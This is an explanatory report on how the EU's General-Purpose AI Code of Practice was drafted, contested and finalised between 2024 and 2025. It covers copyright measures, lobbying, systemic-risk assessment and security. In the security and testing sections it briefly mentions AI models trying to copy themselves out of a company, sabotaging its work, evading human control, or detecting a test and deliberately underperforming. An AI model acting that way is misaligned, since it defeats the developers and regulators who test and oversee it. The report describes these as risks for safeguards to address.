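# The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI: drafting and reception, 2024 to 2025

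## What the code is for, and the three drafts of November 2024 to March 2025

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for providers of general-purpose AI models, the companies that develop these models and place them on the European Union market. Such models, including those behind ChatGPT, can do a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build them into many products. The EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, puts duties on providers but states most of those duties in a sentence or two each. The code, which providers can choose to sign, sets out steps for meeting them.

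Thirteen independent experts wrote the code. They published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and a final text on 10 July 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, organised the work.

### What the AI Act asks of providers

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and to give this documentation to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Providers must also give companies that build the model into their own systems ("downstream providers") enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. They must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training content, using a template that the AI Office drew up separately from the code. Providers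 of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties, but not from the copyright duty, if they publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and information on its architecture and use.

That duty rests on a 2019 directive that permits text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of works, unless the copyright holder objects. Copyright holders object by reserving their rights, often with a machine-readable notice on a website. Article 53 requires providers to detect and respect these notices. Under a recital of the Act, this obligation applies wherever the training takes place.

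Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that use the model. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its hardware against intrusion.

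The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps. According to the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest*, the July 2024 invitation to take part in the drafting, a provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no such risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on factors such as the number of users and the model's autonomy.

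None of this specifies which tests an engineer must run or how good they have to be. EU product law normally leaves such detail to harmonised standards, the technical rules that European standards bodies write. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the AI Act as a law of that type. The standards for general-purpose models did not yet exist, so Article 56 required the AI Office to encourage and facilitate a code of practice, ready by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties took effect. The chairs described the code as a possible bridge to later standards.

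### What a signature is worth in law

Signatories may rely on the code to demonstrate that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. However, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of December 2024 and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of March 2025 both contain a recital in which signatories recognise that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act". The AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken the law. Under a further recital, providers of models with systemic risk remain responsible for risks that no commitment in the code mentions.

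Some commentators have claimed a stronger legal effect for the code. Maiziere (2025), in *EU's AI Code of Practice*, an article for the trade association techUK, wrote that following the code can provide "a presumption of conformity". This would oblige a regulator to treat a product as compliant, on the points a standard covers, until somebody shows otherwise. In its call, the European AI Office reserved the presumption for harmonised standards that it has judged suitable. A provider that declines to sign the code breaks no rule, but it must show compliance by other adequate means.

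Before anyone could rely on the code, the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, had to assess whether it was adequate. The Commission could then approve it through an implementing act, which would give it general validity across the EU. If the AI Office had no code it considered adequate by the time the duties applied, the Commission could write common rules itself. This presumably gave providers a reason to help draft the code, because they would have had less say over the Commission's rules.

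### Who wrote it, and how

The AI Office began the process on 30 July 2024 by opening a public consultation on what the code should contain, which drew 427 submissions. The same day, it invited providers, downstream companies, civil society groups, copyright holders, academics and other experts to join a plenary, the assembly that would comment on each draft. Providers had to show that they did business in the EU or planned to. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first plenary, held online on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

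Participants chose among four working groups. The AI Office appointed the chairs and vice-chairs (together, "the chairs") for their expertise and independence, and also considered gender and geographic balance. Independence included having no financial interest in the outcome.

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
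| 2. Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4. Governance | Marietje Schaake | Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung |

Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, were the best known of the chairs. The chairs wrote the drafts. Everyone else could speak in working group meetings and send written comments, and the chairs decided how to use this input.

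Because the code is addressed to providers, they met the chairs in separate workshops in each drafting round, starting on 23 October 2024, before there was a first draft. The AI Office promised to circulate minutes to the whole plenary. The chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and downstream industry only in the third round, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

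### The first draft: 14 November 2024

The first draft was an outline with many open questions. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024), lists six kinds of systemic risk: offensive cyber capabilities; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; the use of models to automate AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination.

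The draft already contained most of the later safety measures in some form. A provider would write a Safety and Security Framework, its general policy for assessing and limiting systemic risks across its models. It would also write a report for each model to justify going ahead with development or release. The chairs wanted independent experts to assess models throughout their life, and executives and boards to be accountable for systemic risk.

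The draft had three measures on copyright, under which providers were to adopt a policy, keep within the limits of the text and data mining exception, and be transparent about both. Twelve sub-measures set out the details. Providers were to obey robots.txt, the file that lists the parts of a website automated crawlers may not visit, avoid piracy sites, and document their data sources and authorisations.

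Participants had two weeks to respond through the European AI Office's survey, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). For each measure, they chose one of four options, ranging from removing it entirely to leaving it nearly unchanged, and proposed a key performance indicator (KPI) for checking whether a signatory keeps the measure. The form allowed 2,000 characters per answer on transparency and copyright but only 500 on systemic risk, the hardest part of the text. The survey also included a question on how to treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, which the six headings did not name. The AI Office received 354 responses.

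### The second draft: 19 December 2024

The chairs had three weeks between the comment deadline and the second draft. In the opening statement of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they warned that some passages might be unchanged only because they had not reached them yet. The draft was still far more detailed than the first. It had 21 commitments, two for all providers and 19 for providers of models with systemic risk. A commitment is a general promise, and its measures state how to keep it. The chairs now also added their own key performance indicators (KPIs) under the measures.

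The list of risks shrank from six to five. Automated AI research lost its separate heading and became part of "loss of human oversight". The others were cyber offence, the four weapons types, large-scale harmful manipulation and large-scale illegal discrimination. Signatories had to treat all five as systemic risks. They had only to consider a second list, which included accidents in critical infrastructure, surveillance and the abuse images from the survey. The chairs published their criteria for choosing risks, including how fast a harm can unfold, whether it can be reversed, and whether a provider is in a position to assess it. In a note inside the draft, the AI Office questioned whether the list belonged in the code. It suggested that official guidelines might be a better place for it, because systemic risk is a legal concept that has to mean the same for companies that never sign.

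For each risk, providers now had to define tiers of severity in their Framework, including at least one they considered unacceptable, and estimate when their models might reach the tiers they had not yet reached. They would start assessing risks before training and repeat the assessment at milestones, such as each two- to four-fold increase in effective computing power, and at least every six months after release.

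The KPIs set numerical targets for this. Of the evaluations behind the highest risk tier, 80% should be state of the art and 50% should have been reproduced. Another KPI covered elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do. On the highest tiers, a provider was to devote 75% as many engineering hours to elicitation as to its largest internal project outside safety.

The first draft required a company's report on a model to match what the company used internally for its decisions. The chairs dropped this requirement after respondents objected that legal departments would insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it. The chairs asked instead for the reasoning behind a decision, and named the document the Model Report, a name it kept.

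The copyright part grew to eleven measures. Most had key performance indicators (KPIs), and many of the KPIs exempted small and medium-sized enterprises. None of the eleven directly matched the first draft's sub-measure on documenting data sources and authorisations. Part of that sub-measure's content appeared instead in a long table of model documentation, where providers were to state how they had acquired rights to data they already held. This information would go to the authorities but not to copyright holders.

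### The third draft: 11 March 2025

The second draft drew 336 responses, and this time the chairs had about eight weeks to work through them. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dropped every KPI, and the chairs told participants not to expect any in the final code. Their usual reason was "specification gaming", in which a provider meets the number but misses its purpose. For example, a provider could reach the 80% target by leaving its weaker tests out of the report. The chairs also judged the count of engineering hours unsuited to the size and structure of many providers.

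The objection is fair, but the cut had a drawback. The chairs also dropped the aim that risk tiers should, where possible, sit on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". Providers still had to define measurable tiers for the main risks and do their best to track them with indicators, but they would choose both the tiers and the indicators themselves. The AI Office would therefore receive written justifications that it could not easily compare across companies. The chairs tightened the reporting commitments to compensate.

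The list of systemic risks moved to an appendix and became shorter again. Cyber offence, the weapons risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control remained mandatory, while large-scale illegal discrimination moved to the optional list. A signatory had to address an optional risk only if it could reasonably foresee its model posing that risk and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Discrimination can easily fail the second condition, since much weaker systems discriminate too.

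Several other duties became lighter. Events such as a serious incident now triggered reassessment, which had previously been due every six months, and providers no longer had to monitor models after retiring them. They had to forecast dangerous capabilities rather than whole risk tiers, which the second draft had asked for. A new measure allowed a provider to reuse earlier risk analysis for a "safely derived model", such as a fine-tuned version of one already on the market with no known safety flaws. The chairs worried that a broad definition would create a big loophole, and asked for critical feedback on it.

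In the copyright section, eleven measures became six. Peukert and Castets-Renard, in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, presented them as the core of the earlier drafts in simpler and clearer form. Set side by side, the two texts differ in substance as well:

| Subject | December 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the copyright policy | Signatories publish it | Signatories are free not to, but the code encourages it |
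| Access to works | Reasonable efforts to ensure lawful access | No circumvention of paywalls and similar barriers |
| Piracy sites | Avoid "widely known" ones | Reasonable efforts to avoid those that European courts or authorities have recognised |
| Datasets from others | Seek assurances on copyright; failing that, examine samples | Reasonable efforts to learn whether the crawler obeyed robots.txt |
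| Infringing output | Best efforts to prevent overfitting, which can make a model reproduce training works | Reasonable efforts against memorisation that leads to repeated infringement |
| Complaints | About use of specific works; SMEs exempt | About any breach of the copyright commitments; no exemption for SMEs |

The change on datasets matters most because much training material comes from collections that others assembled. Under the March text, a provider could satisfy the measure without asking whether the works in those collections were lawfully available. The paywall rule is firmer but narrower than what it replaced, and only the rule on complaints clearly changed in copyright holders' favour. Both copyright holders and providers were lobbying the chairs over this section.

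Eighteen commitments remained. Two applied to all providers and covered documentation, for which the chairs supplied a standard form, and copyright policy. The other 16 were for models with systemic risk. The first of these concerned the Framework, and the next ones covered identifying and analysing a model's risks, deciding whether those risks were acceptable, and taking safety and security measures. The rest of the 16 dealt with governance: Model Reports, regular checks on whether the Framework was adequate, clear responsibilities inside the company, incident reporting, notifications to the AI Office, record-keeping and publication.

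Three of the 16 commitments asked for things that a company might well not do unprompted. The security commitment concerned theft of unreleased model weights. After complaints that the second draft was too prescriptive, the chairs set a goal of at least level SL3 on a scale from the American research organisation RAND and let providers choose how to meet it. The third draft described SL3 as security that withstands well-resourced non-state attackers, including insiders. The chairs counted AI systems among the possible insiders, since a model might try to copy itself out or sabotage the company's work. Providers that foresaw stronger attackers were to work towards SL4, although the chairs conceded elsewhere in the draft that security at that level did not yet exist.

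Signatories also had to obtain an independent outside assessment before placing a model on the market, unless the model qualified as sufficiently safe. The chairs suggested treating 20 business days as a sign that evaluators had enough time. A provider that found no suitable assessor despite its best efforts could explain this in the Model Report and proceed.

The commitment to protect staff was called "whistleblowing protections" in December and "non-retaliation protections" in March. Under the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories promise not to retaliate against any worker who gives the AI Office or national authorities information about systemic risks, but the promise does not cover workers who go to the press. Signatories must also tell workers once a year about the AI Office's mailbox for such reports, "if such a mailbox exists".

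## The dispute over the third draft and the missed deadline, March to July 2025

Participants could comment on the third draft until the end of March 2025. The chairs then finished the text without publishing another draft, so most of the public dispute concerns the drafts of December and March. Companies complained that both went beyond the AI Act, while copyright holders and members of the European Parliament said the March draft fell short of it.

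### Whether the code went beyond the Act

Google Germany set out the industry's case in a two-page paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* (2025), warning of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". The paper is unsigned, but the German parliament's lobby register, which published it, names Google Germany GmbH as the sender and the Finance Ministry as the recipient in the entry *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). The company sent it on 17 February 2025, three weeks before the third draft came out, so its objections were to the second. Members of the Bundestag received a one-page German version, *AI Act Code of Practice*, the same day.

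Google complained that the chairs had revived ideas that legislators had already debated and rejected. It opposed mandatory external risk assessments, which it said could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks. It also opposed the KPIs, the six-monthly reports and the disclosure of exact parameter counts, proposing broad bands instead of exact counts. On copyright, it wanted providers to have to make only "reasonable efforts" to respect rights reservations and check datasets, and the code to have no effect outside the EU. This last request conflicts with the Act's recital on training outside the EU.

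The third draft met several of these demands, notably on KPIs, six-monthly reassessment and "reasonable efforts", but it kept outside assessment, which trade associations now concentrated on. Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe, whose members include Alphabet, Meta and Apple, called the assessments "burdensome" (Euronews, 2025). Elias Papadopoulos of DOT Europe, another internet industry group, found the draft "somewhat improved" but objected that the AI Act does not require third-party assessment. Twelve European digital associations called the draft encouraging but insufficient, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. In April, the website of the Czech industry confederation SP ČR (2025) carried a similar statement.

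Papadopoulos was right that Article 55 does not explicitly require outsiders to evaluate the models. But a code that only repeated the Act would have given providers no guidance. The underlying disagreement was over whether outside assessment is one way of carrying out the evaluation or a separate duty, and the Act does not settle that.

In late May, Amazon, IBM, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI met Werner Stengg, an official in the cabinet of Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. The companies asked for a code that was "as simple as possible" and stayed within the scope of the Act, and for enough time to implement it after publication, according to published minutes described in the Euronews article *US tech giants ask European Commission for 'simplest possible' AI code* (Kroet, 2025).

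### Copyright

Copyright holders saw the phrase "reasonable efforts" as a retreat. Two days after the draft appeared, the Swedish Rights Alliance's *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* (2025) described the copyright measures as "further diluted". Its main example was that the piracy rule had been limited to sites officially recognised as piracy sites. Court cases take years and there are many pirate services, so the group expected AI companies to find almost any book, film or song on a site that no court had yet ruled on.

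On 24 March, a German coalition proposed a rewording in *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme einer breiten Koalition von Urhebern, Künstlern und Rechteinhabern* (2025), published by the Börsenverein, the German book trade association. Signatories would exclude all piracy sites, "in particular" those that courts or authorities had recognised, so official recognition would no longer be a condition. The coalition also objected to the central role of robots.txt. Copyright holders can use that file effectively only if they know before training which crawlers a company runs, and the draft did not oblige companies to tell them in time. The coalition wanted the code to treat every suitable machine-readable reservation of rights as equally valid.

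On 28 March, 39 organisations representing writers, musicians, journalists, publishers, film producers and others rejected the draft altogether. In European Visual Artists' *Joint statement by a coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders* (2025), they wrote that "No Code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft". The German coalition had argued that a weak code might be worse than none because companies would treat it as their guide to lawful conduct, even without a presumption of conformity. Open legal questions would then be settled against authors in practice before any court had decided them.

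The Brussels economics think tank Bruegel thought the same draft was too strict. Bruegel's *A planned code of practice would reinforce the EU's artificial intelligence copyright* (2025) put the share of online content under a rights reservation at 25% to 30% and rising. Developers can negotiate with a few large publishers but not with millions of individual copyright holders, so Bruegel expected poorer and more biased training data, and an advantage for companies that could afford licences. It accepted the measure against reproducing protected works but saw no economic need for the others, because in its view training alone does not harm copyright holders' economic interests. Most copyright holders would dispute that premise. The chairs could not have satisfied Bruegel, because the right to object to data mining comes from the 2019 directive. Bruegel itself concluded that the law might need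 a fundamental revision.

Bruegel did agree with some of the draft's other critics that its rules on rights reservations and piracy sites left a gap, because they covered only data that companies collect by crawling the web. *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?*, from Communia, an association that campaigns for the public domain, gave the example of Meta, which had downloaded collections containing pirated books over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. The piracy rule would not have applied to those downloads. However, Communia welcomed changes to the rules on access to works and on infringing output, both of which weakened the text from the copyright holders' point of view.

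### Risks to democracy and fundamental rights

On 25 March, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Virkkunen. Five were sitting members of the European Parliament, two were former members, and the eighth, Carme Artigas, had represented the member states during Spain's presidency of the Council. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) protested that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary". They called this "dangerous, undemocratic" and asked her to reject the code if necessary.

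Their legal argument was that the chairs had confused which models fall under the stricter rules with which risks the providers of those models must then assess. A model's capabilities or reach determine whether it falls under the stricter rules. Once it does, the negotiators argued, its provider must assess every kind of risk in the Act's definition of systemic risk, including risks to fundamental rights and "the society as a whole".

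The definition does mention those risks, but it also includes a condition about the capabilities of the most advanced models. That condition, which the negotiators did not quote, gave the chairs a textual basis for their narrower test. "Entirely voluntary" was also an overstatement, because harmful manipulation was still on the mandatory list and signatories could not ignore an optional risk that met the draft's two conditions. But the chairs had invited that reading. According to the magazine Fortune, which published the letter, the official summary of changes referred to risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

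Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's negotiations, told Fortune that he thought US pressure was behind the change and that concessions would never satisfy the Trump administration. He had met AI Office staff on the day of the letter and left the meeting hopeful. Marietje Schaake, one of the chairs, welcomed the letter's suggestions, while the Commission reserved its position until the final draft.

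Reporters Without Borders left the process on 2 April. Its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said that the code contained no concrete provision to protect access to reliable information (quoted in De La Feld, 2025, *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*).

### The letter from the US government

The US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments in spring 2025. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) revealed the letter on 25 April in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*, written for the news service MLex, and reported that the Mission opposed adopting the code in its current form. A Bloomberg report followed on 26 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025).

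Neither government published the letter, so its contents are known only from people who spoke to reporters. The Star's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, a reprint of the Bloomberg report, relies on one such person for the most important details. This person said the Mission called the code excessively burdensome, criticised the AI Act as well, and asked the EU to pause implementation of the whole Act until it had dealt with American concerns. The reports do not say which provisions the Mission objected to.

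Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed that the letter had arrived. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*, the Commission did not intend to give way.

In early May, an AI Office official told Euronews that American companies remained "very proactive" and that their attitude had not changed with the new administration, but could not say whether they were likely to sign (Kroet, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*). The AI Office had an obvious interest in presenting the process as healthy, but the account is plausible because a company could take part in the drafting to improve the text from its own point of view without promising to sign it. Meta was still involved in May, although it had said in February that it would not sign the version then under discussion.

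### Access and influence

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published a study of the drafting, *Coded for Privileged Access*, on 30 April. They had interviewed participants, several anonymously, and obtained confidential lobby papers that Google and Microsoft had given to member states. They claim that large technology companies had better access to the chairs than anyone else and used that access to weaken the code.

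The evidence that providers had better access is strong. The reported list of companies invited to the provider workshops included fifteen US companies, nearly half the total. About 350 other organisations could attend only the working groups and plenaries. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool, other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves. Sources told the two groups that the AI Office never circulated the promised minutes of the provider workshops. Civil society organisations got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and a participant from the free-expression group Article 19 said officials told them only minor changes were still possible.

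Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that Regnier answered that nobody had received "structural favouring" and all participants could engage "through the same channels". His second point is hard to reconcile with workshops that only providers could attend. A better defence would have been that the code is addressed to providers and that the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society. Google had complained to the Commission in January that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

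The evidence that companies influenced the third draft is mainly its change on discrimination. In their papers, Google and Microsoft asked in identical wording for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and in the third draft it did. The wording suggests that the companies coordinated, or at least copied from a common source. But the papers went to national governments, and the study does not trace how the request reached the chairs or whether the workshops played a part. The chairs could also have made the same change based on the Act's definition.

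The copyright changes are similar. Google had asked for "reasonable efforts" and the third draft used that phrase, but Communia, which is not allied with the large technology companies, also welcomed some of the looser wording. Nor did the companies get everything they wanted, since outside assessment stayed in the text. Separating influence from coincidence would require comparing the changes with all 336 responses to the second draft. Lobbying probably contributed to the weaker text, but the study does not show how much.

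The groups also criticised the consultancies that supported the AI Office. Wavestone, the lead contractor, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. Insiders said the contractors prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic. In June, the groups turned to the European Ombudsman, according to Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*.

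On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a more serious allegation about access in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. They wrote that the Commission had given leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission, but they gave no source for the claim. They also argued that officials had weakened their own position by treating signatures from large companies as the measure of success, because companies could then win concessions by threatening not to sign. In their view, the Commission could approve the code even if those companies refused.

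### The missed deadline and the call for a pause

The timetable was slipping before the dispute peaked. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the third draft was due in the week of 17 February but appeared about three weeks later. Comments were open until the end of March, which left the chairs roughly a month to produce a final text by 2 May.

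The code missed its deadline. An AI Office official told Euronews in May that the Commission had received requests to keep the consultations open longer, but did not say from whom. Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, attributed the delay partly to criticism from US technology companies and the Trump administration. Both explanations may be true, and the tight schedule probably contributed.

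Providers were meant to have three months with the code before their duties began on 2 August. The delay used up most of that time and became an argument for postponing the duties. Poland raised a possible pause at a meeting of EU ministers on 5 June, and the Czech Republic wanted one of at least two years. On 1 July, a group of European technology executives, founders and investors cited the missing code and asked for a pause until the law was clear, according to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025).

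Two days later, the heads of 46 European companies published a similar appeal, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). In the letter, which the EU AI Champions Initiative hosts, they asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the duties for general-purpose models and on the rules for high-risk AI systems, which were due in August 2026. Most signatories, such as Airbus, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz, are better known as users of AI than as developers of general-purpose models. Arthur Mensch of the French model developer Mistral was an exception. Earlier in the year, according to Nemitz and Oueslati, he had said that Europe's main problem was fragmented markets and slow adoption of AI, not regulation.

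On 4 July, the Commission refused to pause the AI Act. "There is no grace period, there is no pause," Regnier told reporters, because the deadlines were set in law, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. He left room for delay only on the voluntary code. The day before, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) had quoted him as saying that the AI Board was considering the end of 2025 for implementing the code, still well before enforcement began in 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones. The final code came out on 10 July, 23 days before the duties applied.

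## What the final code of 10 July 2025 requires, and what changed from the third draft

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models and contain one commitment each. The 40-page safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. It has ten commitments, down from sixteen in the third draft, mainly because the chairs merged several. They also dropped or softened a few duties and made others stricter.

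### Transparency

The transparency commitment is almost word for word the same as in the March draft. Signatories must document everything listed in the Model Documentation Form by the time they place a model on the market, though they need not use the form itself. They must update this information when the model changes and keep old versions for ten years after the model went on the market.

The form marks who may see each item. Downstream providers receive the items marked for them without asking. The AI Office must request its items, and national authorities must request theirs through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary.

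| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Computation used for training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training methods and the reasons for them | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the provider obtained and selected its data | Yes | Yes | No |
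| Types of data and their general origin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | No | No | Yes |

Google had asked for broad bands instead of exact parameter counts, and the form uses bands for everyone except the AI Office.

Downstream providers can ask for more information if they need it to understand the model or to comply with the AI Act. The signatory has 14 days to answer, except in exceptional circumstances, and may protect its trade secrets. The AI Office sets a deadline in each of its own requests. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing this information but gives the public no right to it. A publisher who wants to know how a company acquired a dataset must rely on the separate summary of training content that the Act requires.

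### Copyright

The copyright chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has five measures, which cover the signatory's copyright policy, lawful access to works, rights reservations, infringing output and complaints. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had a sixth measure, on data the signatory had not crawled itself, but the chairs deleted it.

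| Subject | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Piracy sites | Reasonable efforts to exclude officially recognised ones that have no substantial legitimate use | Exclude sites officially recognised as persistent infringers on a commercial scale |
| Rights reservations | Obey robots.txt; best efforts to obey other suitable protocols | Obey robots.txt and other suitable protocols |
| Information about crawlers | Reasonable measures, such as publishing it | Publish it and offer automatic notice of changes |
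| Infringing output | Reasonable efforts against memorisation that leads to repeated infringement | Appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against infringing copies of training works |
| Complaints | Signatories may refuse unfounded or excessive ones | Signatories must act on them within a reasonable time, with narrower exceptions |
| Data from others | Reasonable efforts to learn whether the crawler obeyed robots.txt | No measure |

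The July text is stricter for companies that run their own crawlers. No measure still contains the phrases "reasonable efforts" or "best efforts", which copyright holders had attacked. The law firm Freshfields concluded that the final copyright chapter "significantly raises the bar for compliance".

Some of the copyright holders' objections still apply. The piracy rule covers only sites that a European court or authority has recognised as infringing, the condition that the Rights Alliance criticised in March. The rule on protocols other than robots.txt is narrower than the German coalition wanted. Signatories must obey these protocols only if a standards body has adopted them, or if copyright holders use them widely and EU-level talks have led to general agreement on them.

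The deleted measure was weak, but it required signatories to make some inquiries about datasets that others had assembled. The final text says only that EU copyright law still applies to such data. A signatory that trains on a downloaded collection of pirated books may therefore break the law without breaking any specific promise in the code about where its data comes from. The deletion widened a gap in the March draft that the think tank Open Future had pointed out in *Is Web Scraping the Only Copyright Concern for AI?* (2025).

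Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the think tank European Policy Centre, called the copyright language too vague and too narrow to make companies respect the law. They pointed out that companies also train on data from their users, connected devices and live data streams. They mistakenly thought the measures extend to third-party datasets, so the measures are even narrower than they believed, which strengthens their case.

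Copyright holders gained firmer rules on crawling, but companies that obtain data in other ways gained more freedom, so the chapter does not clearly favour either side. The chairs also added a statement that following the code does not amount to complying with copyright law, and that signatories must check each member state's national law. This partly addresses the German coalition's fear that the code would settle open legal questions in practice, although companies may still treat it as their guide.

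### Safety and security: which risks a company must assess

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets deadlines for a signatory training a model that will pass the threshold of 10^25 operations. The signatory must complete its Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of giving the Commission the notice the Act requires, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

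The Framework sets out the company's risk tiers, the safeguards it would need at each tier, and its estimate of when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached. The March draft had required only forecasts of dangerous capabilities. At least once a year after release, the company must review whether the Framework is adequate and whether staff have followed it. The chairs moved such adequacy assessments into the commitment on the Framework, though Torchio and Goodger wrote that the final code had removed them.

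During training, the company runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, for example after a certain amount of computation. Before release, it carries out a full assessment, which starts with deciding which risks to examine. Four are compulsory:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model could help people to carry out attacks or cause accidents, for example by reducing the expertise they need.
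- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could help someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples it has to draw on include discrimination, loss of privacy, harm to mental health, damage to democratic processes and child sexual abuse material. From the resulting list, it selects the risks that are systemic under the Act's definition. It describes this process in its Model Report.

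The final code requires companies to search for other risks, which replaced the list of optional risks that had angered the Act's negotiators in March. Torchio and Goodger welcomed the change but overstated it when they wrote that the final version makes no distinction between systemic risks. After its search, a company may still conclude that discrimination, for example, is not a systemic risk of its model.

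According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, Voss said on behalf of the negotiators that the code still narrowed the scope of the Act and created legal uncertainty. They also complained that the Commission had not consulted Parliament on the late changes, although most providers had reportedly received the full final draft.

The safety chairs read the Act differently. Their joint statement appears on *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial website with the code's text, run by one of the vice-chairs. The statement describes the "core component" of systemic risk as specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If they are right, a company can leave out forms of discrimination that weaker models cause just as easily. The final code did not resolve this disagreement, but a company that leaves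 out discrimination now has to show the AI Office how it reached that decision.

### Testing the model

For each risk, the company describes scenarios in which the harm could occur, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate". Testers must try at least as hard to bring out the model's abilities as likely misusers would. They must also guard against the model detecting a test and deliberately underperforming. The code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations.

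Many of these duties require methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". The code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice, and best practice as what providers of such models accept as best. The standard can therefore rise without anyone amending the code, but the companies that must meet it also help to set it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, had made a related criticism, saying that the March draft drew largely on companies' existing practices.

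Whether the phrase is definite enough depends on who has to use it. The glossary gives engineers a fair amount of practical guidance, suggesting large enough samples, repeated runs and keeping test questions out of the training data. The AI Office has a harder task, because to show that a company's tests fell short it must establish what the forefront was at the time. The December draft's numerical targets would have made that easier, although companies could have gamed them. IAPP reported that Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe, by contrast, found the final text still too prescriptive and beyond the scope of the Act.

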